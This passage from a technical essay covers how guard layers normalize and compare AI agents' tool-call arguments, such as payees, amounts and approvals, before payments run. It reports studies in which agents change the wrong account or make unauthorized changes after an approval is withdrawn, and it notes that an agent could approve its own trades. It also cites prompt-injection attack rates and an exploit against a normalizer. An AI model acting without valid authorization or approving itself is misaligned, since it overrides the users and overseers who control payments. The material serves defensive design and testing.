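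The tool's scores have also changed. According to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021), an upgrade in January 2021 added a new algorithm to the two older ones. OFAC warned that results might differ and advised users who had tested the old version to repeat their tests.

A hit only starts an inquiry. OFAC's *Weak Aliases* sets out how a person should judge one:

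1. Check that the hit comes from an OFAC list and not from some other watch list.
2. Compare the types. If the payee is a person and the entry is a ship, the match is not valid.
3. Check how much of the name matches. If only one of two or more names does, such as the surname, the match is not valid.
4. Compare the whole entry, including address, nationality, passport number and birth date, and obtain any details that are missing for the payee.
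5. See whether a number of similarities or exact matches remain.

These steps correspond to the middle zone of Fellegi and Sunter's rule, with a person weighing the fields. OFAC also distinguishes names that are useful for finding a candidate from names that are useful only for confirming one. Some listed people have weak aliases, such as "Hassan the Old", that would produce many false hits in a search. OFAC does not generally expect companies to search for these aliases, but it does expect companies to use them when judging a hit found another way.

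The later steps are necessary because even identical names can belong to different people. Smith and colleagues describe two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Their national ID numbers and fathers' names differ, but the rule-based matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98, and no threshold on the name could separate them.

An agent should use the score only to stop a payment, never to permit one. When a person clears a hit, the system can store that decision with the customer's identifier and the list entry, so that later payments to the same customer don't need the same review. A change to the customer's record or the list entry should cancel the clearance.

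### Resolving the name once

In a permit rule, the usual remedy is to keep approximate matching out of the rule altogether. A lookup turns the name into a stable identifier, the user confirms the record behind that identifier, and every later call uses the identifier:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | `find_payee` | "Anna" | P-2041, Anna Ruiz, Seville; P-3377, Anna Ruisch, Ghent |
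| 1 | `confirm_payment` | P-2041, EUR, 125000 | user saw "Anna Ruiz, Seville, account ending 4402" and said yes |
| 2 | `send_payment` (proposed) | P-2041, EUR, 125000 | none yet |

The rule then compares P-2041 with P-2041 by exact equality, which is transitive and gives the same answer every time. The agent only has to copy the value, as in AWS's rule about looked-up accounts. The tools in *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents, already work this way. One tool finds possible user IDs from a partial or misspelled name, and the tool that sends a message accepts only an ID.

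Loose matching still happens at step 0, but an error there does less harm because the user sees the result. The confirmation tool has to use the identifier to read the name, city and account from the payee database itself. If it displayed whatever text the agent supplied, the agent could show "Anna Ruiz" beside somebody else's identifier. The screen also has to show details that distinguish the candidates, because "Pay Anna Ruiz?" doesn't help a user whose company has two suppliers of that name.

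### Duplicate, merged and reused identifiers

An identifier refers to a record, and records don't always correspond one to one with people. If Anna is in the database twice, as P-2041 and P-5120, comparing the two identifiers gives a false mismatch. When the user has confirmed a payment to one record, a permit rule rejects a payment to the other. Similarly, a block or limit on P-2041 doesn't cover P-5120.

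To deal with duplicates, a company can run entity resolution over its database in advance and store a group number with each record. Forbid rules and limits then compare group numbers (the loose relation described earlier), while permit rules compare the identifiers themselves (the strict one). Some group numbers will be wrong, but in this design an error can only block a payment that should have gone through or miss a duplicate that exact comparison would also have missed.

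Merging the duplicates causes another problem. If the user confirms a payment to P-5120 and an administrator then merges that record into P-2041, the payment to P-2041 no longer matches its confirmation. The layer could treat the old identifier as the new one, but if the merge was a mistake, a confirmation for one person would then cover a payment to another. Pavani and colleagues warn that a false merge is often permanent and that it carries over to other systems. For payments, it is safer to ask the user to confirm again after any merge that affects the payee.

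Reuse, the reassignment that Thaler warns about, is the most serious of these faults because exact equality can't detect it. In an example from Cedar, a new user who is given a former user's name automatically gets everything existing policies grant to `User::"jane"`. Cedar calls unique, never-reused values critical for security and recommends UUIDs, long identifiers that software generates so that no two are the same. Since a UUID means nothing to a reader, Cedar suggests putting the person's name in a comment. The engine ignores comments, so a reviewer still has to check that the name and the UUID belong together.

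Reuse of a name is unlikely to matter within a one-hour time window, but block lists and standing approvals can stay in force while a name passes through several owners. Email addresses are poor identifiers for such lists because one inbox can have several addresses.

### The step that the rule does not check

With good identifiers, the rule can check that the agent uses the record the user confirmed, or at least one that a lookup returned, but not that the record belongs to the Anna the user meant. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) measured this error on 60 tasks with people, documents and accounts chosen to be easily confused. Agents that acted directly never chose the wrong tool, but in 24% to 26% of runs they used the right tool on the wrong target.

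Agents may even write themselves instructions for guessing which contact a name refers to. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's first attempt to send an email failed because it used names where the tool required addresses. It then wrote itself a guideline to look up each name and, if several contacts matched, to pick the best match by exact name, same city or most recent contact, asking the user only if the choice was still ambiguous. A rule that requires the address to come from a lookup would accept any of those picks.

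How often agents guess wrong depends heavily on what the lookup returns. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated shop whose lookup finds a customer by name and zip code and returns only the first match. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When that customer came first, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest Claude and GPT models did so in about a fifth. Each wrong account number came from a lookup, so a rule that checked only whether the number came from a lookup would have allowed the change.

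A better model or a stricter prompt can't solve this on its own. If a lookup returns the same result whether one customer fits or two, Zhao and colleagues show that an agent is equally likely to act in both situations before it asks a question. They compared other lookups, using a simulated user who knew the customer's street:

| What the lookup returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
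| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the user's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

The first three rows average over both orders of the two customers. Agents completed 66.0% of the tasks when the shop had only one such customer, so the street check did not measurably reduce task completion. Partly hiding the street worked less well than its row suggests, because in nearly two thirds of conversations the agents named the other customer's street while reading the options aloud for the user to choose from.

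A temporal rule can enforce part of this. If the lookup reports how many records match, the permit rule can require either a count of one or a confirmation in which the user chose among the candidates. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested gates of this kind, which hold back a call until its target is clear. The gates eliminated wrong targets in their tasks, but the agents completed fewer tasks directly because they stopped to ask.

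Such a rule needs an accurate count of matches, and many tools don't provide one. Zhao and colleagues sampled tools for agents and found that about two in five of those that cap their results don't indicate when more records exist. Even an accurate count doesn't reveal a wrong search term. If the user says "Anna Reis" and the agent searches for "Anna Ruiz", a single match is still the wrong person, and only a user who reads the confirmation will notice. The street check admits anyone who knows where Anna lives, so Zhao and colleagues note that a real deployment must also authenticate the caller.

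## Making the checked value the value that is executed

Even when the user has confirmed the right Anna and the rule compares the right record, the tool can still act on something else. The policy engine compares the values, but the payment service parses the call separately before moving the money. If the two interpretations differ, the service makes a different payment from the one the rule approved.

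What a normalization layer guarantees depends on where it works along the route from the agent, past the engine, to the tool:

| Position of the layer | The rule compares | The tool acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the engine, replacing the arguments | standard form | standard form |
| Before the engine, adding the standard form as an extra field | standard form | original |
| After the engine | original | standard form |
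| Inside the tool | original | the tool's own reading |

Placing the normalization layer after the engine is the worst choice, because the rule still blocks harmless variants and any normalization mistake happens after the check. AWS says its temporal policies "do not transform requests". The engine allows or denies a request and logs the context of its decision, so normalization has to happen in other software, either in front of the gateway or in the tool.

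### Five designs for the same payment

| Design | Assumption | Failure | Sign in the logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand exact copies and let the agent retry | Both tools accept the same spelling | Legitimate calls never pass | Repeated denials of calls that differ only in format |
| Reject anything not in standard form | Every tool accepts the standard form | A tool requires another form | An allowed call, then a format error from the tool |
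| Normalize a copy for the rule | The tool reads the original as the layer does | The tool acts on a value that the rule never compared | An ordinary "allow", but a receipt that differs from the confirmation |
| Rewrite the call | The standard form means what the original meant | The tool acts on a value that nobody asked for | The tool's arguments differ from the agent's |
| Pass a reference to a stored value | Nobody can forge the reference or change the value | The agent picks the wrong reference, or someone edits the record | A valid reference with the wrong details behind it |

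Exact copying suits account numbers but, as an earlier section showed, not Anna's payment.

Rejecting nonstandard values fixes this if the confirmation tool changes too. The tool can take the lower-case address, the integer 125000 and "EUR" as arguments and format them for the screen itself. Both steps of the trace then contain the same values, and the original formula permits the payment under exact equality. If the canonicalizer c is idempotent, the layer needs no separate test for standard form, because a value x is in standard form exactly when c(x) = x. The design fails when two tools require different forms of the same value. Stripe takes currency codes in lower case, for example, so a layer that accepts only upper-case codes would block every Stripe call that includes a currency.

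### Normalizing a copy for the rule

Normalizing a copy is the easiest design to add to an existing system. The layer fills in an extra field such as `recipient_strict` for the rule to check, and the payment service receives the original recipient.

Let T(x) be what the tool does with the argument x, and let E(s) be the effect that a standard form s describes, such as "pay €1,250". The rule establishes that c(x) equals the standard form of what the user confirmed. The payment is the confirmed one only if the tool also satisfies

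```
T(x) = E(c(x))      for every x that the layer accepts
```

The engine can't check this equation, because it decides before the tool runs. Three calls show how the equation can fail while the rule finds a perfect match:

| The call | The layer's reading | What the payment service does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| contains `amount` twice, first 125000 and then 12500000 | keeps the first: €1,250 | keeps the last: pays €125,000 |
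| contains no currency | assumes euros | uses the currency of the payee's account and pays ¥125,000 |
| names "Anna.Ruiz@example.com" after an update made the service's lookup case-sensitive | anna.ruiz@example.com | pays a different customer |

The first call is possible because programs differ in how they treat a repeated name in a JSON object. The layer can reject calls with repeated names or missing fields. It can't detect the update, so whoever maintains the layer needs to be told when the tool changes.

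None of these failures show up in the engine's log, since it contains two equal standard forms and an "allow". To make them visible, the layer should record the original call, the standard form and the tool's receipt under one call number. Software can then compare each receipt with the confirmation. This catches the error only after the payment has been sent, but perhaps soon enough to cancel it.

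Preventing a mismatch between the checked and executed values requires knowing how the tool will interpret the arguments before it acts. The payment service could offer a `prepare_payment` tool that parses the arguments and returns the customer number, amount and currency it would use, along with a draft number. The user confirms the draft, and `send_payment` takes only the draft number. Because the payment service has already canonicalized the arguments, the rule checks the same values the service will use, as long as the draft doesn't change.

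Without such a preview, normalizing a copy still has one advantage over rewriting the call. For example, the layer might wrongly remove full stops from addresses when annaruiz@example.com belongs to a stranger. If the user confirms anna.ruiz@example.com and the agent copies it correctly, the service receives the original address and Anna gets the money. Rewriting the call would send the money to the stranger. With a normalized copy, the error does harm only if the agent supplies annaruiz@example.com, which the check would wrongly accept.

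### Rewriting the call or replacing it with a reference

A layer that rewrites the call would send the same payment to the stranger, even though both the user and the agent used the right address. But rewriting also removes the differences in the table that come from the form of the call, because the service receives one amount and an explicit currency, which can't be interpreted differently.

The confirmation screen should show the rewritten values, because the service will use those. Rewriting also invalidates any signature that covers the original call, so the layer has to run before anyone signs. A safer variant inserts the value from the matching confirmation into the call, much as Django's fix sends the reset link to the stored address.

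With a reference, the agent calls `send_payment` with only the confirmation number "cf-83", and the payment service fetches the recipient, amount and currency, so the agent can't misspell them. The agent can still choose "cf-82", a payment to Ben, but the user has confirmed that one too. It is more serious if somebody changes the bank account behind Anna's customer number after the confirmation, because the reference still matches but the money goes to a different account. To prevent this, the store should keep a fixed copy of what the user confirmed, including the bank account.

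References also keep values out of the call, so other rules, such as a daily cap on amounts, can't be applied to them. The layer has to look up the amount and add it as a field for the engine, and the log should contain the details as well as the reference number.

### Canonical JSON and hashed approvals

A rule that compares an approval with a call field by field protects only the fields its author remembered to include. The alternative is to bind the approval to the whole call. Software puts every argument into one JSON object, turns the object into text and computes a hash of that text. The approval stores the hash, and a later call passes only if its hash matches.

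JSON can express the same data in many ways, so both sides need a fixed form. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), sorts the names in each object, removes the spaces between elements and writes each number and string in one way. These two objects

```
{"currency": "EUR", "amount": 1250.0}
{ "amount": 1.25e3,   "currency": "EUR" }
```

both become

```
{"amount":1250,"currency":"EUR"}
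```

JCS standardizes the notation and leaves the meaning of each value alone:

| Difference | Same text after JCS? |
| --- | --- |
| order of names in an object | yes |
| spaces and line breaks between elements | yes |
| 1250.0 and 1.25e3 | yes |
| "A" and its escape code "\u0041" | yes |
| 1250 and "1250" | no |
| "EUR 10" and "10.00 EUR" | no |
| "Anna.Ruiz@…" and "anna.ruiz@…" | no |
| the two Unicode spellings of "é" | no |
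| order of elements in a list | no |
| a missing field and a field set to `null` | no |

The canonicalizers for individual fields therefore have to run first. JCS treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, so long account numbers belong in strings.

A hash turns the comparison into exact equality between two short strings, which any engine supports. Hashes can't support a condition such as "at most €1,250", and when two hashes differ, the log doesn't show which field caused it unless the canonical text is stored beside each hash. Anyone can compute a hash, so if the agent could write the approval record itself, the record also needs a signature made with a key the agent doesn't hold.

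Canonicalization isn't always necessary. According to the *AP2 Mandates Extension* of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), ordinary request signatures cover the raw bytes because the receiver verifies them immediately over the same connection. UCP requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) for proofs of a user's consent because they must remain verifiable for months and pass through several systems that may reserialize the JSON. A merchant's signature covers the whole checkout except the field that holds the signature, so it no longer verifies if software drops a field it doesn't recognize.

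### Payment mandates in AP2

AP2's signed mandates use hashes to tie a purchase to its payment. When the user is present, version 0.2 works like this:

1. The merchant signs the final checkout and sends it to the shopping agent as a token, a piece of encoded text.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate and a payment mandate and passes them to the "Trusted Surface", an interface that AP2 doesn't allow to rely on a language model.
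3. The Trusted Surface shows the contents to the user, obtains consent and signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's token, called `checkout_hash` in one and `transaction_id` in the other.
4. The provider of the user's card or account verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment credential.
5. The merchant hashes the token it sent for approval and compares the result with `checkout_hash`. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same checkout.

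If the merchant changes the price after the user has agreed, the new token has a different hash, so the old mandate doesn't cover it. UCP also compares the checkout's number, totals and items with the current session. It defines separate error codes for a mandate with a bad signature and a mandate that belongs to a different checkout, so someone reading the log can tell which error occurred.

The hash covers the encoded token, not the JSON inside it. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* explains that all parties have to hash the same representation and recommends storing that exact text in case of disputes. This comparison doesn't need a canonicalizer because no party has to rebuild the text from data.

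A hash can reveal the data it was made from if that data is easy to guess. Someone who sees the hash of a small purchase could try every likely item and price until one matches. AP2's specification prevents this by requiring a signature method that gives a different result each time. UCP points out that another part of AP2 accepts any method if the content is unpredictable enough. An author who puts hashes of payments in a log can add a random number to each object before hashing it.

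Equal hashes show that two mandates refer to the same checkout, but not that their contents agree, so a verifier must still compare the payment amount with the checkout total. When the user isn't present, an open mandate can list allowed payees, and AP2 requires the actual payee to be "present" in that list without specifying which fields must agree. A merchant record has a required `id`, a required name and an optional website, but the sample list omits the `id`. A verifier that compared whole records would therefore reject the right merchant if its record included an `id`. Comparing only the `id` would be better, provided that every list includes it and the same party always assigns it.

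### What the person saw

A person approves what is on the screen, but the hash covers data that the person can't read. The approval is therefore reliable only if the software generates the display from the exact text it will sign and shows everything that affects the outcome. AP2's *Glossary* connects this to dynamic linking, a requirement that the payer explicitly consent to details such as the amount and the payee.

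The readable version of a document can differ from the signed one, as it does in AP2's documentation. The sample checkout with a price of 199.0 also appears there as an encoded token, which decodes to a price of 19900. The mismatch is harmless in an example, but on a confirmation screen the user would see one price and sign for another.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. Cursor showed a command without some of its arguments, and OpenClaw had a similar flaw. In another, a user approved a plugin at one fixed version, but Claude Code installed the newest code from a branch with the same name. In the other five, the approval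 still applied after a change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

Agent frameworks also differ in how they match approvals to calls. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by position in a list, while OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up a decision stored under the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

AWS's rule for large trades in the private-banking example is looser still. It requires an `approve_trade` event with the status "approved", but compares neither the security nor the amount. An approval of a $30,000 purchase of one stock would also permit a $55,000 purchase of another. A small trade made after the approval would use it up, because the rule counts every completed trade. The status is also an *input* of `approve_trade`, so an agent that can call the tool can approve its own trades unless the tool itself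 requires a person to confirm them.

### Approvals that end before the call takes effect

An approval can match the call in every field and still be out of date. For example, the user might withdraw a confirmation after the engine has found it and allowed the payment, but before the service sends the money. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authorization in the same indivisible operation that makes the effect permanent.

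At that moment, five conditions have to hold for the same approval. The approval is live and covers the exact effect, the facts it depended on still hold, any steps that had to finish first have finished, the executed request matches the approved one, and nobody has canceled the path of execution. Suppose a user gave approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket and approval 4 for version 8, and then withdrew approval 4. A checker that looks separately for any live approval and any current version finds both, although no live approval covers version 8. The payment rule has the same weakness if it takes the recipient from one confirmation and the amount from another.

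CommitGate, the system that implements this, selects a complete justification and passes it to the service that makes the change. When approvals and payments belong to different services, the approval service issues an expiring, single-use reservation for the exact effect. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same operation as the payment. If the user withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation can remain valid until it expires, so its lifetime should be short.

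It isn't enough to instruct the agent to stop when an approval ends. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with such an instruction and then changed the approval or a condition behind it. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
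| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The denominators for Fable are smaller because its provider refused some requests. A timely notice helped every model, but a tool for looking up the status helped much less because most models seldom used it after the change. When the service checked the approval, no unauthorized change went through, which follows from the design. The check added less than a millisecond on average to a path that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. It relies on the policy's author to list every fact that matters, and on every change going through the checked service.

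### Where each argument may come from

Two other proposals control the source of a value as well as its content. In Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, a language model that sees only the user's request and the tools' trusted descriptions writes a permission for each expected call. Each parameter is of one of three kinds:

| Kind | Check | In the payment example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned | equals a value from the request or a trusted record | the user typed the amount |
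| Derived | appears in the output of a named tool in this session | the account number comes from a specified bill |
| Free | none | a note to the payee |

A program that doesn't use a language model checks every call and reserves one use of the permission before the tool runs, so a repeated payment fails. The agent receives each denial as feedback and can continue with the authorized value. If a task needs a step that the plan left out, a separate model can grant a new permission.

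The check for pinned values is exact, so the formats still have to agree. If a user types "€1,250" and the tool expects 125000, the model that writes the permission has to convert the amount. The model then acts as a canonicalizer, and the checking program will enforce any mistake it makes. The check for derived values can be too loose. If a bill contains both the supplier's account and an attacker's, both appear in the tool's output, so the permission has to name the field as well as the tool to exclude the attacker's account.

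On the AgentDojo benchmark with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 21.2% to zero. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, and runs took 1.63 times as long. The result was weaker on AgentLAB, whose attacks unfold over many steps. Li and colleagues report that the share of attacks that succeeded there fell from 76.3% to 29.4%.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a stricter gate, called CXI. It handles each action in six steps:

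1. It converts the action to a standard form and records it in a manifest.
2. It checks that each protected field has a permitted source.
3. It checks that someone authorized the exact effect, such as the change a patch makes to a repository.
4. It checks that the call may happen at all, and how often.
5. It uses up that permission and receives a lease to execute.
6. It runs the action through the controlled tool.

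The manifest contains hashes of the action and its authorizations, so any edit after the check makes execution fail. A value from untrusted text can fill a protected field only through a typed release, which trusted code issues for that field alone. For example, a release may allow a file path from an error log to be used as the file to edit, but not to determine which command runs. CXI also has opaque handles, but their purpose, unlike the payment reference's, is to let the agent quote untrusted text without giving that text any authority.

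In 400 programming tasks, the gate admitted no unauthorized action, and agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the remaining 169, 73 failed because the gate couldn't parse the model's output, 61 lacked an authorization for the effect, and 35 ran with authorization but didn't solve the task. In 720 AgentDojo runs, agents completed 199 safely, and the gate again admitted no unauthorized action. These results don't test whether the policies were right. CXI enforces whatever effect the validators accept, so a validator that treats two different payees as the same would produce a valid manifest for the wrong payment.

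Ensuring that the values match also leaves other problems open. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues that an agent's actions reflect the user's intent only if the tools, the source of instructions, the agent's judgment and the flow of data are all sound. An equality rule mostly concerns the flow of data.

### When the canonicalizer changes during a session

Updating a canonicalizer can make its new standard forms incompatible with the old ones. Suppose version 1 writes euro amounts in cents and version 2 writes them in whole euros. The user confirms €1,250 under version 1, and the trace stores 125000. After the update, the agent proposes a payment of €125,000, whose standard form is also 125000. Because the two forms match, the rule permits a payment 100 times larger than the one the user confirmed.

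The simplest protection is to store the canonicalizer's version with each standard form and refuse to compare forms from different versions. If the versions differ, the user has to confirm again, and the log shows both version numbers beside the refusal. CXI has a similar safeguard. Its manifest includes the revision of the software that interprets the action, so an authorization from before an update doesn't match a manifest from after it.

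A layer can avoid these refusals by keeping one version for a whole session, unless the update fixes a security flaw. It can also recompute old forms from the original values, which is right when the update corrects a mistake in the canonicalizer. But when the tool has changed its units, the layer has to interpret each old value by the rules that applied when the call occurred, so the trace must also record the tool's version.

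AP2 puts a version number in the type of each mandate, such as `mandate.payment.1`, and requires software to match the whole string. Its documentation is again inconsistent, because the table of fields gives the value as `mandate.payment`, and a mandate written that way would fail the exact comparison.

AWS invalidates existing sessions whenever someone changes an engine's policies, partly to ensure that every relevant event has the expected structure. Updating a separate normalization layer presumably doesn't invalidate sessions, because the layer isn't a policy, so the operator has to end them deliberately. In the new session, a permit rule errs toward refusal because earlier confirmations no longer count, but the total counted against a limit on refunds or transfers restarts at zero. If such a limit has to survive updates, the service that makes the payments should keep the running total.

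## Testing a normalization layer before and after deployment

A normalization layer can help more when correct arguments often differ in form from the values they came from. If agents copied every value exactly, the layer would add risk without fixing anything.

### How often a correct value has no exact copy

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, traced the arguments of correct tool calls back to their sources in three benchmarks. FC-RewardBench has 630 single requests, each with a correct and a wrong call. ComplexFuncBench has multi-step tasks with long tool results, and FinTrace has financial queries. A program put each value in the first class that fitted:

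| Class | Where the value occurs |
| --- | --- |
| Visible | word for word in the part of the conversation that a checking model receives |
| History only | word for word in the full history, but outside that part |
| Format | in the history after one change, to capitals and spacing or to the way of writing a date, a number or a true/false value |
| Default | in the tool's description, as a default or "don't care" value |
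| No source | nowhere, by these tests |

Of the 1,719 correct values in FC-RewardBench, 46% were visible and 11% were defaults. The other 43% needed a change of format or had no source. In ComplexFuncBench, 17% of 1,639 values appeared only in the history and 28% had no source. In FinTrace, 29% of 7,428 values had no source.

The acceptance rates of the checking models limit how many correct values in ComplexFuncBench can be format changes. One model, set to accept 90% of all correct values, accepted visible values 18.96 percentage points more often than the rest. Since it can't accept more than 100% of the visible values, the rest make up at most 10/18.96, or 53%, of the total. History-only values and values without a source account for 45%, so format changes account for at most 8%.

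That ceiling understates the need for normalization because the program checked for only a few kinds of change. In the payment to Anna Ruiz, it would class the capitalized recipient as a format change. It would find no source for 125000, which is a different number from 1,250.00, or for "EUR", since the confirmation contains only "€". The values classed as having no source therefore include both unit conversions, which a canonicalizer can handle, and values that the agent had to infer. A rule that required an exact earlier copy of every argument would reject at least 28% of the correct values in ComplexFuncBench.

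The study's main result bears on whether a language model could replace the comparison. Ma and colleagues gave seven checking models (the largest with 27 billion parameters) part of the conversation and one proposed value. They set each model's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values. On ComplexFuncBench and FinTrace, every model accepted correct values outside its view 23 to 36 percentage points less often than visible ones. Missing text does not fully explain the gap. In FC-RewardBench, the models received the whole request and a description that stated the default, yet they accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than visible values.

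In a controlled test with 257 requests, the researchers hid the correct value and left a wrong one in view. Four models ranked a correct value above a wrong one in only 40% to 49% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. In the remedy, called DeRef, a second model reads the full history without seeing the proposed value and writes down what the value should be and where it comes from. With that note, the same four models ranked the correct value higher in at least 98% of comparisons.

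The models also followed wrong notes. When the researchers changed only the value in the note, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench. In 14 cases, all four models reversed both of their verdicts. In two of these, the right and wrong values differed by a factor of 100 (16 and 1600, 5.0 and 0.05), and the tool's description didn't specify the unit. Using a model therefore doesn't remove the need to declare a field's unit, such as euros or cents.

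*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each call against conditions before it runs and checks the result afterwards. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark built on real tool servers, the system rejected 29.4% of all calls. Rejections for invented values or entities made up 8.4% of all calls, and rejections for violating the tool's schema or format made up 5.1%. These figures include any mistaken rejections, and a schema check can miss an amount in the wrong unit. A layer that loosens matching to accept badly formatted calls must still reject calls with invented values, which were more common among the rejections.

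Elkoussy and Perez measured how well seven models copy values in their AgentLTL benchmark, whose tools take integers. On arguments taken directly from the prompt, the models passed between 74.1% and 100% of checks, and five of the seven passed at least 98%. On complete sets of arguments, including values computed from earlier results, the range was 68.1% to 99.6%. Formatting differences hardly arise with integers, so a canonicalizer would have fixed almost none of these failures.

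### Why a benchmark's normalizer is unsafe in a rule

Benchmarks also need a rule for when two arguments are the same, and their code is tempting to reuse. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts seven benchmarks to one format and scores them with one set of matching rules. The rules bring dates and lists into a common form, and treat the string "40.7128" and the number 40.7128 as equal. They convert other strings to lower case, delete punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and ignore spaces, so "A black cat" equals "blackcat".

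That is reasonable for a search phrase. Applied to the arguments that permit rules protect, the same steps would merge these values:

| Field | The user confirmed | The agent could also use | Common form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | anna.ruiz@example.com | anna@ruizexample.com | annaruizexamplecom |
| File path | /data/old/budget.txt | /data-old/budget.txt | dataoldbudgettxt |
| File path | /data/keys.txt | /data/../keys.txt | datakeystxt |
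| Branch and account | B12-345 | B123-45 | b12345 |
| Amount as text | EUR 12.50 | EUR 1250 | eur1250 |

The first row is the most dangerous. Deleting the "@" removes the boundary between the username and the domain, so an attacker can move the "@" without changing the normalized address, then register the resulting domain, such as ruizexample.com, if it is unused. In the last row, the payment becomes 100 times larger.

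The problem is worse for tool names, because Liang and colleagues delete digits from them too. Their rule would treat `approve_level_1` and `approve_level_2` as the same tool, so a junior employee's approval would count as a senior employee's.

When this comparison fails, they fall back on ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Scores of 0.7 or higher count as a match. "Pay Anna Ruiz 1250 euros" and "Pay Anna Ruiz 9250 euros" share four of five words in order, so they score 0.8 and match. Their fine-tuned model got 27.4% of single-step calls right by the strict comparison and 49.1% with the fallback.

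In a benchmark, a false match adds an undeserved point to a score. The correct answer is known, and nobody chooses a spelling to exploit the matcher. Benchmark authors can also leave out hard cases. Liang and colleagues excluded tools whose schemas mention dates or times, because one source benchmark converts "tomorrow" to a calendar date and another keeps the word. A normalization layer in front of a booking tool has to handle both calendar dates and words like "tomorrow".

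The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another test of tool calls, compares each argument with a set of allowed answers, as Ma and colleagues describe. When the agent runs, a rule has only the value that the user confirmed to compare against. Anyone who wants to reuse the leaderboard's string-matching code, or any other benchmark's code, should first run the pairs in the table above through it.

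### Tests before deployment

The cheapest tests need no tool and no recorded session. For every value x that the layer accepts, a program can check two equations:

```
c(c(x)) = c(x)
c(read(write(c(x)))) = c(x)
```

The first test checks idempotence: normalizing a value twice should give the same result as normalizing it once. The second test writes the standard form to the log, reads it back and normalizes it again. This catches errors such as a number that returns as a string and gets multiplied by 100 a second time. The inputs for both tests should include every distinct value from past traces, plus variants with extra spaces, different capitalization and rearranged punctuation. UniToolCall's string rule fails the idempotence test on the initials "T H E" because the first pass removes the spaces and gives "the", which the second pass deletes as an article.

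Next come pairs of values with known answers. If the layer has a strict and a loose relation, each pair needs an expected result for both:

| Argument | Pair | Strict | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | "€1,250.00" on the screen, 125000 in the call | match | match |
| Amount | 1250 and 125000, both in the call | no match | no match |
| Email | anna.ruiz@Example.com, anna.ruiz@example.com | match | match |
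| Email | anna.ruiz@example.com, annaruiz@example.com, server's rule unknown | no match | match |
| Path on Linux | /data//budget.txt, /data/budget.txt | match | match |
| Path on Linux | /data/budget.txt, /data-old/budget.txt | no match | no match |
| Account code | "0077" and "77", tool's rule unknown | no match | match |
| Payee | P-2041 and its suspected duplicate P-5120 | no match | match |

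Any two values that match under the strict comparison used for approvals should also match under the loose comparison used for blocks. If two spellings of a payee's name matched only under the strict comparison, the user's approval of one spelling would also cover the other, but a block on one would miss the other. A program can test this on every pair of recorded values.

Handwritten test pairs contain only the confusions their author thought of, and a company's own records supply more. The tester runs the strict canonicalizer over every customer's address and groups identical results. Any group that contains more than one customer number is either a false match or a duplicate record, and both deserve attention before the layer is deployed. The same method works for account codes and for the paths in a shared directory.

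Random samples help estimate an error rate, but they need to be large. If 300 matches drawn at random from real traffic include no false match, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce a clean sample of that size about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The expected answers must come from the tool, not from the canonicalizer under test. For each pair, the tester sends both spellings to a test copy of the tool, starting from the same state each time, and compares the receipts or the resulting records. A read-only lookup is enough if it uses the same parser as the action. The tester should rerun these tests whenever the tool changes.

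A test can miss an error that it shares with the rules it checks, as happened in an experiment by Yu and colleagues. They compared their compiled airline rules with a separate set written by hand, and all 228 refusals in recorded sessions were correct under the handwritten rules. But in a sample examined more closely, four refusals had no support in the airline's policy. The compiled rules had blocked cabin changes for passengers with basic-economy tickets, which the policy allows, and the handwritten rules contained the same mistake.

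A language model did not judge calls reliably either. In another audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the handwritten rules disagreed on 77 calls. The recorded facts showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these and that the rules had missed a violation in three. Most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, for example whether one "yes" covers several changes.

### Replaying recorded sessions

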